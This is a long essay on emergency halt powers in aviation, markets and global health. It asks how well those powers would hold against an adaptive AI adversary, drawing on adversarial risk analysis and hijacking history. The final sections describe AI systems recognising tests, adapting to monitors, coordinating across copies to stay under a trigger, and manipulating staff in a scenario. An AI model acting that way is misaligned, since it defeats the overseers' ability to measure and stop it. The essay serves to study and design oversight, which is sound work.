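# Emergency powers built for passive hazards, and how far they hold against an adaptive AI adversary

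## How standing emergency powers work in aviation, markets and global health

A standing emergency power, which planners also call pre-delegated authority, lets a named person, body or machine halt an activity as soon as set conditions hold. Lawmakers, regulators or treaty parties grant it in advance. Civil aviation, stock exchanges and international public health all rely on such powers to some degree. People considering how to stop an AI system that escapes control often cite these powers as models, but how well they fit depends on how they work in detail.

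The main reason for granting the authority beforehand is speed. In July 2002 a DHL freighter and a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet collided over southern Germany. According to Code7700, a private website for pilots, 14 seconds passed between the first warning in the DHL cockpit and the instruction to descend, which is too little time to convene a meeting. Other dangers develop more slowly, but information about them is worst when action would help most. In December 2010 a task force of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, therefore drafted guidance on volcanic ash under which authorities should send out alerts when an eruption looks likely, "regardless of the extent of information available". EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sent the draft to airlines with its bulletin *Flight in Airspace with contamination of Volcanic Ash*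 (2011).

Every regime of this kind has four parts. The first is a detector that measures the danger, such as a radio receiver, a weather model, a share index or a health ministry with a duty to report. The second is a trigger, either a number or somebody's judgement, that determines when the measurement is a reason to act. The third is an authority, human or mechanical, with the right or duty to act, usually overriding whoever is normally in charge. The fourth is the halt itself, with its scope, its length and the condition for resuming normal business. One part can be strong while another is weak, as when a regime has an excellent detector but nobody entitled to act on it, or a firm legal power that depends on a measurement nobody trusts.

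### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), most commonly a version called TCAS II. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, updates its tracking data every second and calculates whether any of them is on a converging path. The crew first hears a traffic advisory, a warning to look out. If the paths keep converging, they hear a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb or descend. According to *Use of TCAS*, a notice from ICAO's safety group for the Americas (RASG-PA), the equipment works independently of air traffic control and takes no account of the controller's clearance or the pilot's intentions. It acts on any transponder signal it receives, including false ones.

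The rule on collision-avoidance alerts is unusually clear about when power passes from controller to pilot and when it returns. Under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, pilots must follow an RA at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite sense, and may deviate only as far as the RA requires. A controller who hears of an RA may not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Once the aircraft leaves its clearance, the controller also stops being responsible for keeping it apart from any aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges the crew's report that they are back on their clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

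A TCAS resolution advisory (RA) takes priority over a controller's instruction because the two aircraft's units coordinate, one sending its crew up and the other down. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that this coordination fails if one pilot obeys the controller instead. ICAO warns in its procedures that controllers may contradict an RA without knowing it. This happened in 2002, when the Bashkirian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend although their RA told them to climb. The DHL crew also descended, as their RA required, and the collision killed 71 people.

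On most aircraft TCAS II has no link to the autopilot, so the manoeuvre happens only if the pilot flies it. EASA calls the crew's timely response the most important single factor in how well ACAS performs. It has warned that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard a resolution advisory when they believe they can see the other aircraft.

### Volcanic ash

Ash can erode and choke jet engines, and until 2010 the international advice was to avoid it at any concentration. That year the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and European states closed much of their airspace for days. Prata and co-authors recount that the old approach became unworkable during the crisis, and regulators came under pressure to reopen airspace where forecasters expected little ash. The UK Civil Aviation Authority worked out concentration limits in consultation with the engine maker Rolls-Royce,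 the Met Office (the British weather service) and other regulators. Europe had a rule before the eruption, but could not keep it in force for more than a few days and had to write a replacement in a hurry.

The European contingency plan from ICAO (2010) classed ash contamination as low up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, medium between 2 and 4, and high from 4 upwards. In its 2011 bulletin, EASA added a floor of 0.2 milligrams to the low band and dropped the earlier zone names, including "No-Fly Zone".

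The numbers stand in for something the charts do not show, which is how much ash an engine swallows. ICAO's *Concept of Operations for Volcanic Hazard Information for International Air Navigation* (2026) cites a Rolls-Royce notice of 2017 on its RB211 and Trent engines. An hour at 4 milligrams per cubic metre should not significantly erode their safety margins, and neither should two hours at 2 milligrams. The two are the same dose, concentration multiplied by time:

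4 mg/m³ × 3,600 s = 2 mg/m³ × 7,200 s = 14.4 g·s/m³

An aircraft that crosses a 4-milligram band in ten minutes therefore receives a sixth of the tolerable dose, even though the chart shows it in the worst zone.

Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres measure volcanic ash, each in its own region. The Met Office runs the London centre and feeds data from satellites, test flights, weather balloons and ground instruments into a dispersion model. National aviation authorities may restrict or close airspace, but airlines make most of the decisions. In the UK, an airline needs a safety case that the regulator has accepted before it flies in medium or high ash contamination, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. EASA's current bulletin, reproduced in Transport Malta's *Volcanic Ash Safety Risk Assessment* (2023), advises crews to avoid visible ash and advises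 states to close airspace only as a last resort, except close to the volcano. These recommendations are not binding.

So the regime has moved away from halting flights. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled only 900 of 90,000 European flights, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority takes as a sign that the new approach works. The comparison with 2010 is loose, because the eruption and the winds were different. In a November 2025 exercise that simulated an eruption of Katla, no participating state closed its airspace. It was the fifth exercise in a row without a closure, which ICAO (2026) counted as a major achievement.

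The trigger levels are also changing. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) describes a new forecast service with thresholds at 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre, which the London and Toulouse centres have run since 27 November 2025. Air with 4.5 milligrams of ash per cubic metre is "high" under the European plan but "medium" under the new service. ICAO's European members have made aligning the plan with the new service a priority, and the Met Office intends to retire its charts that use the old bands in late 2026 or 2027.

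### Market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading for a short time when a measured quantity crosses a set level. The New York Stock Exchange has had them since 1988, the year after the market crash (Fortune, 2020). The quantity is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which the exchanges compare throughout the day with its previous day's close.

The notice of Rule 7.12 in the Federal Register (2020) sets three levels, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. Level 1 or Level 2 stops trading in all US shares and options for 15 minutes, which NYSE describes as a minimum, and Level 3 ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 apply only from 9:30 in the morning until 3:25 in the afternoon, while Level 3 applies at any hour. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls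 7 per cent, recovers after the pause and falls 7 per cent again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the index falls by a percentage set in a rule that the regulator approved beforehand. The halt is meant to give traders a pause before a severe decline exhausts the supply of buyers. On 9 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Fortune calculated the remaining triggers that day as falls of 385 and 594 points, which implies a previous close of about 2,970 and a Level 1 trigger near 208 points. Because the triggers are percentages of the previous close, anyone could have calculated them the night before.

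Volcanic ash is a passive hazard, meaning its behaviour does not depend on the rules people use against it. Falling prices are only partly passive, because sellers know which price levels trigger a trading halt. In January 2016, China dropped its market halts within a week of introducing them, after traders rushed to sell before trading stopped.

### The WHO declaration

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the slowest of the four regimes and has the weakest power to halt activity. Its powers come from the International Health Regulations, which have been in force since 15 June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. The WHO depends heavily on governments for its measurements. A state that finds a possible international emergency must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing it. The trigger is a legal definition with no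 numerical threshold. A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event meets this definition after hearing non-binding advice from a committee of outside experts.

The Director-General can then issue recommendations on matters such as travel, trade and screening at borders. Governments may ignore them.

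After COVID-19, WHO members added a higher level of emergency, the "pandemic emergency", in amendments adopted on 1 June 2024 that took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. Rau's IAS's *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, a briefing from an Indian exam-coaching school, says the event must already be an international emergency, and its cause must be a communicable disease that spreads widely across countries, overloads health systems, causes serious social and economic disruption and requires rapid international action. Under the adopted wording, a high risk of the spread, overload or disruption is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up.

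Declaring a higher level of health emergency gives the World Health Organization no new power to stop anything. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* states that the Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding, and Germany needed its own law to approve the amendments.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Measurement | Trigger | Authority | Halt |
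|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne collision avoidance | Transponder replies, refreshed every second | Converging paths, as the equipment calculates them | Cockpit equipment, over the controller; the pilot must comply | A climb or descent off the cleared path, until "clear of conflict" |
| Volcanic ash in Europe | Observations and a dispersion forecast | Bands starting at 0.2, 2 and 4 mg/m³ (new ICAO service: 0.2, 2, 5 and 10) | Airlines, under risk assessments that regulators accept; states may close airspace | Avoidance of visible ash; closure as a last resort |
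| US market-wide circuit breakers | S&P 500 against the previous close | Falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent | A rule that the exchanges apply automatically | 15 minutes at the first two levels; the rest of the day at the third |
| WHO emergency declaration | Largely reports from governments | A legal description, which the Director-General judges | The Director-General, after expert advice | Non-binding recommendations; each state decides |

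The four cases suggest a pattern, though they are too few to establish a general rule. When a response is needed within seconds or minutes, the trigger is mechanical and the halt is compulsory. When there are days or weeks to decide, people use judgement, and those a halt would harm have more say over whether it happens. An AI emergency could plausibly require a response as fast as in the first group while raising questions as contestable as those in the second.

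### The model reaches AI

China has written AI into its general emergency planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies these four phases to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four grades of severity, and recommends automatic real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

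Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current AI rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they want regulators to require frontier safety policies. These policies commit a developer in advance to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to apply specified protections when a model crosses a threshold. This supplies a measurement and a trigger. Zhang and colleagues place the policies in the first two of the four phases, and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. The closest their survey comes to a halt is a voluntary framework from July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, under which crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

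American proposals also borrow from other fields. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. It recommends a government unit for AI emergencies, regular drills, and "triggers" that specify when a response plan starts. It also recommends placing auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

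But one of the scenarios they use to test these ideas has no counterpart in the older regimes. A company lets a new AI system automate much of the company's research. The system can tell when it is being tested, and the company's scientists fear that this will spoil later tests. The evaluators do not believe they would know if it were lying. It wins the trust of employees and helps its allies argue against those who want stronger safety measures. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, but the people responsible for stopping it cannot determine whether it is.

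Emergency powers in aviation and global health rely on the hazard not reacting to the rules, and those in markets rely on this in part. An ash cloud does not thin to 1.9 milligrams per cubic metre because the next band starts at 2, two converging aircraft do not study the collision-avoidance rule, and a virus does not spread faster or slower because the Director-General is about to declare an emergency. If the hazard can read the rules, the measurement, the trigger, the authority and the halt may no longer work as intended.

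## Why a hazard that chooses needs different rules from one that does not

Volcanic ash does not respond to the limits regulators set, so forecasters can use past eruptions to predict the next one, and regulators can publish those limits without making them less effective.

Pathogens adapt, but without foresight. A drug or a test removes some variants, and the ones that remain multiply. In 2006 Swedish laboratories found a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests detect. The deletion arose by chance and survived because the tests missed it, so clinics had been sending infected people home untreated. The strain had become common in the counties that relied on those tests. Adaptation of this kind eliminates many individuals and begins only once a rule is in force, so a bacterium cannot prepare for a test that a health ministry has announced for next year.

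An agent with foresight can adapt to a rule before anyone has applied it. It learns the rule by reading the published text, watching, or asking someone, then predicts the rule's effects and acts on that prediction. Hijackers do this, as do traders who sell ahead of a trading halt. Whether AI systems do it too is a question of evidence. They might also adapt without planning, through selection, as bacteria do, because training that penalises whatever a monitor detects will favour behaviour it misses.

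Most emergency regimes rest on an estimate of how likely a hazard is and how bad it would be. When the danger comes from an agent that can think ahead, that estimate can change what the agent does.

### Risk estimates that an attacker can use

Engineers who studied reactor accidents developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the ways a system can fail, put a probability on each and multiply by the damage. After the attacks of September 2001, US national laboratories proposed the same method for terrorism to the new Department of Homeland Security, which came to rely on a formula with three factors:

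risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs × damage from a successful attack

Ezell and four co-authors defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism in 2010, arguing that probabilities of attacks do not differ in kind from probabilities of natural disasters or engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, considered this a dangerous mistake. They argued mostly from small invented cases, which makes their argument easy to check.

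The probability of an attack depends on how the attacker chooses, and the three-factor formula has no term for this. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker understands how they did it. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the middle one. The top two now have a probability of zero, and better experts would not help, because the attacker would respond to their list in the same way. Now suppose instead that the attacker has no idea what would work and copies the defender's top entry. The experts' prediction would then be correct even if they had ranked the attacks at random. The list could be identical in both cases, since only the attacker's decision rule has to differ.

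A risk formula built for passive hazards has no term for patience. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who strikes only on a day when his chance of success is at least *p*. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 each day. An attacker with *p* = 0.5 then waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while one with *p* = 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Both face the same defences, so the probability of success also depends on the attacker. Anyone who designs a halt has reason to worry about this, because a patient opponent could produce the same long quiet spell as a harmless system.

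Keeping the risk assessment secret solves only part of the problem, since the attacker can do his own research. Suppose he can attack either port A or port B, but not both. Both sides know that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at A and 0.6 at B, and that a successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. A standard PRA predicts that the attacker will choose B, where he is more likely to succeed, and so recommends defending B heavily.

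But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and goes ahead. Otherwise he turns to A, where he succeeds three times in ten. Brown and Cox calculate the lives that each defence would save:

heavy defence of B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light defence of both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The same arithmetic gives the expected deaths for three kinds of attacker.

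| What the attacker can check beforehand | Heavy defence of B | Light defence of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would work (he picks A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Light defence of both ports leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker can check nothing, and 198,000 fewer if he can check everything. A defender who wants to limit the worst case, and does not know how much the attacker can check, should choose light defence of both ports. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, which they call robust optimisation. The defender considers all the attack probabilities that fit what he knows, then picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

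In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans does more expected harm than one who has to guess. He attacks less often, with probability 0.72 instead of 1, because he stays at home if he finds that neither plan would work. But every attack he makes succeeds, so with no defence the expected death toll is 720,000, against 600,000 if he had to guess. Brown and Cox nevertheless conclude that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, and they advise that a defender can gain by letting opponents see how good the defences are. This example does not support that advice, though it may well be right.

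Track records can mislead as badly as forecasts. In another of their cases, the defender's files show that 46 per cent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of 1,011 type B attacks. A defender relying on these files would probably strengthen the defences against A, without knowing that the attacker used his elite teams for nearly all the A attacks and his ordinary teams for nearly all the B attacks. The gap in success rates may therefore reflect the teams' skill rather than weaker defences against A.

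| | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary teams | 5% | 10% |
| All attacks together | 46% | 11% |

Type B is the easier attack for every kind of team, so if the defender hardens A and the teams switch to B, each kind roughly doubles its success rate. A log of which evasions a monitor has caught in AI systems would have the same flaw if strong and weak systems had tended to try different evasions.

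Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort trying to predict where an attacker will strike and more on infrastructure that keeps working, or recovers quickly, wherever the attack comes. They add that US military planners already assess infrastructure against the worst attack an adversary could carry out.

### Concentrating against chance, spreading against an opponent

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found an exact solution for how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites when damage falls in a straight line as spending rises. If chance decides which site suffers, the defender does best to concentrate money where it has the most effect, but if an opponent decides, it is best to spread the money so as to lower the worst damage that any site could suffer. Neither answer matches the common practice of dividing the money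 in proportion.

Suppose site A could lose 100 and site B could lose 60. The defender has six budget units, each of which reduces the possible loss at one site by 10. If a passive hazard strikes, it hits A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Each unit therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1 if spent on A and by 0.9 × 10 = 9 if spent on B. The defender does best to spend all six units on B, which reduces the possible loss there to zero and leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

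An opponent who sees this attacks A and inflicts 100, the same damage as if the defender had spent nothing. To limit the loss, the defender has to spend each unit on whichever site would suffer more in an attack. The first four units cut the damage at A from 100 to 60, the same as at B. The last two go one to each site, which leaves both at 50.

| Units on A and B | Possible loss at A and B | Expected loss from chance | Loss from an opponent |
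|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 100 and 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 and 4 | 80 and 20 | 26 | 80 |
| 4 and 2 | 60 and 40 | 42 | 60 |
| 5 and 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 and 0 | 40 and 60 | 58 | 60 |

Splitting the units in proportion to what each site can lose would put 3.75 on A and 2.25 on B. The expected loss would then be 40 from chance and 62.5 from an opponent, so this split is not the best one against either.

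Protection against an opponent is expensive when there is no opponent. The even split costs 50 where concentration would have cost 10. So it matters how strongly the defender suspects that somebody is choosing. Up to the even split, each unit that moves from B to A adds 8 to the expected loss from chance and takes 10 off the loss from an opponent. If *q* is the probability that an opponent is behind the danger, the move pays when

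10*q* > 8(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 4/9

Below about 44 per cent, a defender who cares only about the average should leave everything on B. Above it, the defender should switch to five and one. The switch is abrupt because the example assumes constant returns, and with diminishing returns the best split would shift gradually. A defender who could not survive a loss of 100 would want to protect A at a much lower percentage. The possibility of an intelligent opponent does not by itself make levelling the right policy. Volcanic ash centres rightly concentrate their effort where the volcanoes are, because volcanoes do not respond to gaps in coverage.

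An opponent may also want something other than what the defender fears most. *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* shows that the best defence depends on how the attacker values the targets and how much risk the attacker will accept. In the example, if the defender puts four units on A and two on B, an attack would do 60 damage at A or 40 at B. An opponent who cares twice as much about damage at B values the 40 there as 80, and so attacks B. The defender loses 40 instead of 50. If the defender has misjudged the opponent, who in fact cares about both targets equally, the opponent attacks A and the defender loses 60.

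### Probabilities that move with the defence

None of this obliges a defender to give up probabilities. For Ezell and his co-authors, a probability expresses what the analyst currently knows, so an analyst with incomplete information can estimate the odds of where a terrorist will strike, just as with a tornado. Brown and Cox quote their modest claim that expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Somebody also has to divide the budget, and any division favours some sites over others, so an official who refuses to estimate attack probabilities still relies on implicit ones.

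Years before this dispute, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, had worked out a way to put the attacker's choice inside the probabilities. Analysts first estimate, for each group and each type of attack, how likely the group thinks it is to succeed and how much it would value success. Multiplying the two gives the expected utility of the attack to the group. The probability of a given type of attack, if the group attacks at all, is then its share of the total:

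P(attack *i*) = expected utility of attack *i* ÷ sum of the expected utilities of all the attacks open to the group

The analysts spread probability across the group's options because they are uncertain about its preferences. Paté-Cornell and Guikema write that if the analysts knew those preferences for certain, they could give the group's best option a probability of one. After each period both sides learn, and the analysts update the model as they would in a game. The paper's numbers are fictitious, and its value lies in the method.

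The probabilistic method works well for the two sites and gives the same division as the worst-case reasoning. The calculation assumes that the opponent values each site by the damage he could do there and expects to succeed equally often at either, so the probability that he attacks a site is proportional to the possible loss there. However the defender spends the six units, the possible losses at the two sites add up to 160 − 60 = 100. With all six units on B, the opponent is certain to attack A, and the expected loss is 100. With four on A and two on B, it is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. With five on A and one on B, it is 50, the lowest possible. The naive analyst's mistake was to keep the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9 however the money was divided.

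The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Brown and Cox agree that an analyst could model what an attacker will learn before acting, but they doubt that experts can supply the inputs. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting, in which, as they summarise it, expert judgements did slightly worse than random guesses. Paté-Cornell and Guikema acknowledge that their own model makes strong assumptions. It treats attackers as rational decision-makers, although real people often are not, and it assumes that each group plans one type of attack at a time.

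Analysts can estimate a terrorist group's preferences from its published aims and decades of past incidents. For a misaligned AI system, they would have to estimate preferences that are themselves in doubt. Worst-case reasoning requires only a list of what the opponent could do and how much damage each option would cause. That list may also be incomplete, but engineers can extend it without knowing the system's preferences.

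### Metal detectors and the attacks that moved

Civil aviation offers a test because the same authorities have had to deal with weather and volcanic ash as well as hijackers. In September 1970, President Nixon ordered airlines to deploy surveillance equipment against hijacking, according to a National Academies history of American aviation security. In February 1972, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required airlines to screen all passengers by behavioural profile, metal detector or other approved means. Metal detectors began to appear at airports in January 1973.

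Metal detectors worked as a defence against hijacking. The economist William Landes reported in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed their introduction. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with especially full details for those before 1986. They found that people made fewer new attempts once metal detectors raised their chance of being caught.

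Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied other transnational terrorist attacks as well as hijackings. They used quarterly counts of each type of attack from 1968 to 1988 and a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each count from the recent history of all of them. They added terms for the start dates of six policies. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, sieges with hostages, and assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources as firms do, so when one type of attack takes more resources they switch to a similar one.

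Kidnappers and hijackers can both gain ransom, prisoner releases and publicity. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) plots both kinds of incident from 1968 to 1990. In the three years after January 1973, hijackings dropped steeply while other hostage-taking rose. The switch probably led to more deaths, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. Similarly, when the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attackers struck less often on embassy grounds and more often at diplomats outside them.

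The effect on hijacking also weakened. Between 1978 and 1981 hijackers got past the detectors with plastic guns, and around 1980 a series of people seeking asylum in Cuba threatened crews with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. A metal detector is a precisely defined trigger, and the hijackers had found weapons that did not meet the definition.

Displacement may have cancelled much of the gain from airport metal detectors. A 2006 systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, gives the results. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more incidents of other kinds, with no statistically significant effect on the two combined. The detectors may still have done some good overall, because the count gives the seizure of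 a full airliner the same weight as the kidnapping of one person. The five studies are also not independent evidence, since most of them cover the same two decades. They compare periods before and after a date, and the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers in February 1973, a month after the detectors were installed. No method that relies on dates can fully separate the effects of the two.

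Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, dispute the idea that attacks always move elsewhere. They tracked how groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived changed their methods, targets and weapons. Some kinds of attack rose, while others fell even though nobody had taken new measures against them, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. We would expect this mixture if the people stopped at the airport had different aims. Someone who wants a free flight to Havana gains nothing from kidnapping an ambassador, but someone who wants prisoners released has several other ways to press for it. Reducing whichever exposure is worst is the right policy against the second person but largely wasted on the first.

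### The hijackers of 2001 and the order to land

Until September 2001, the FAA had American crews follow the Common Strategy. They were to avoid resistance, go along with a hijacker's demands, land the aircraft and leave the rest to the police. This was sound advice because most hijackers of the previous thirty years wanted something they could get only by bargaining, and for that they needed living passengers.

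The nineteen men who seized four airliners on 11 September 2001 wanted to use the aircraft as weapons. It helped them that the crew and cabin were trained to sit still, and they appear to have counted on it. On two of the flights a hijacker announced that the aircraft was returning to the airport, and on one of those he also mentioned demands. The hijackers had no demands that anyone could have met, and were imitating the kind of hijacker for whom the FAA had written the rule.

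The check-in procedure failed in a similar way. It picked out about half of the nineteen for extra attention, so the trigger worked, but the attention went to their luggage. The authorities had in mind a bomber who checks in a suitcase and stays behind, so staff made sure these passengers had boarded before their bags were loaded.

Dugan and colleagues observe that the attackers of 2001 seemed largely indifferent to the individual costs and benefits that criminologists usually measure. They certainly had foresight, since they planned for years and exploited rules they had studied. The regime was built on a wrong assumption about their preferences, the same mistake that turns a loss of 40 into a loss of 60 in the two-site example. Here the error was far larger, because a rule that had protected passengers from one kind of hijacker exposed them to another.

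At about 9:45 a.m. on 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered every civil aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order. Some 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, which was an impressive feat of coordination. By then, two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center and a third had hit the Pentagon. The order did not stop the fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers had controlled for a quarter of an hour.

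Sliney's order did close the sky to any other attackers who were waiting to act, though nobody has established that there were any. Controllers could not tell which of the thousands of aircraft overhead might have hijackers aboard, and the order did not require them to. This was worst-case reasoning, with no estimate of where the next attack would come from, and it stranded a great many passengers and lost a great deal of business. However quickly it is given, a grounding order works only if pilots obey it. Sliney's order cleared the sky of harmless aircraft, but an aircraft with a hijacker at the controls would have flown on. An instruction to an AI system to shut itself down would have the same limit, whereas cutting its power would not depend on the system's cooperation.

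The people aboard Flight 93 abandoned the Common Strategy before any authority had revised it. Several learned by telephone what had happened to the other aircraft, and the passengers worked out that the strategy's premise was false. A little over seventy minutes after the first crash, they attacked the hijackers, who flew the aircraft into a field in Pennsylvania.

### The cockpit door

Within two years of the September 11 attacks, aviation authorities required airlines to fit large passenger aircraft with reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside. In case the pilots lose consciousness, a crew member shut out of an Airbus A320 cockpit can type an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay. But hijackers could beat that code out of a flight attendant, so Airbus also gave the pilots a switch that blocks the keypad for several minutes, which leaves the final decision to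 whoever is inside.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let in and then tried to break the door down. The door held, as designed, and about ten minutes later Lubitz flew the plane into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. On the outward flight that morning, while alone in the cockpit, he had set the autopilot to an altitude of 100 feet for short periods, apparently as a rehearsal.

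The lock was a reasonable defence against an attacker in the cabin. But it relied on whoever sat in the cockpit being trustworthy, and it left the captain no way to intervene if they were not. Of the two sites, the defenders had put heavy resources into the cabin and left the cockpit the more exposed. They had some warning, because in November 2013 a captain with the Mozambican airline LAM had locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard.

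Two such cases do not make the doors a mistake. Nobody has repeated the attack of 2001, and the doors are probably part of the reason, although passengers may have done as much by fighting back now that they expect hijackers to kill them. Attacks that people never attempted leave no record, so we can count the 183 deaths in these two cases but not any attacks the doors deterred.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. This puts a second person within reach of the door without changing the lock. It helps only if the same thing has not gone wrong with both people. In 2016 EASA softened the advice and let airlines assess the risk themselves. German airlines dropped the practice the following year, arguing in part that it made crew members open the cockpit door more often.

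## What AI systems have shown of foreseeing the rules applied to them

The hijackers of 2001 had years to study American security rules, and a reason to do so. Until 2025 there was little evidence on whether AI systems do anything similar. Researchers have since tested models for this, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 produced more evidence than any of the tests.

Foresight comes in degrees. A trader who faces the 7 per cent trading halt could show any of four levels of it.

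| Level of foresight | What the trader does |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the rule exists | Can say that trading stops when the index has fallen 7 per cent |
| Behaving differently when the rule seems to apply | Places smaller orders whenever the index is close to 7 per cent down |
| Planning around the rule within one task | Has a block of shares to sell today, and sells it before the index gets there |
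| Planning around the rule over long periods or across many copies | Agrees with other traders to spread their sales over weeks, so that no single day's fall reaches 7 per cent |

Knowing a rule is harmless in itself. If an agent behaves differently under the rule, it spoils the measurement, because the detector records only how the agent acts when it expects to be monitored. If it can also plan within a task, it may get what it wants before the halt begins. The last row is the most worrying for AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and copies that share information can divide up work that would look alarming if one copy did it all.

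*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists evaluation awareness, monitor awareness and selective monitor-adaptive behaviour among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Evaluation awareness means recognising a test as a test, monitor awareness means recognising when somebody is watching, and monitor-adaptive behaviour means acting on that knowledge. The list is not evidence that any model does these things.

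### Recognising a test

The best controlled evidence concerns tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that examines AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 kinds of test unlike the training material, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent before the training to 0.4 per cent after it.

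Some of the fall in covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent may come from models recognising the tests, and the researchers said they could not exclude this. In their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, the models often remarked that they were probably being evaluated, and they did so more often after the training. The researchers also found causal evidence that models commit fewer covert actions when they take a situation for a test than when they do not.

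The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the same trend more broadly. Models now more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

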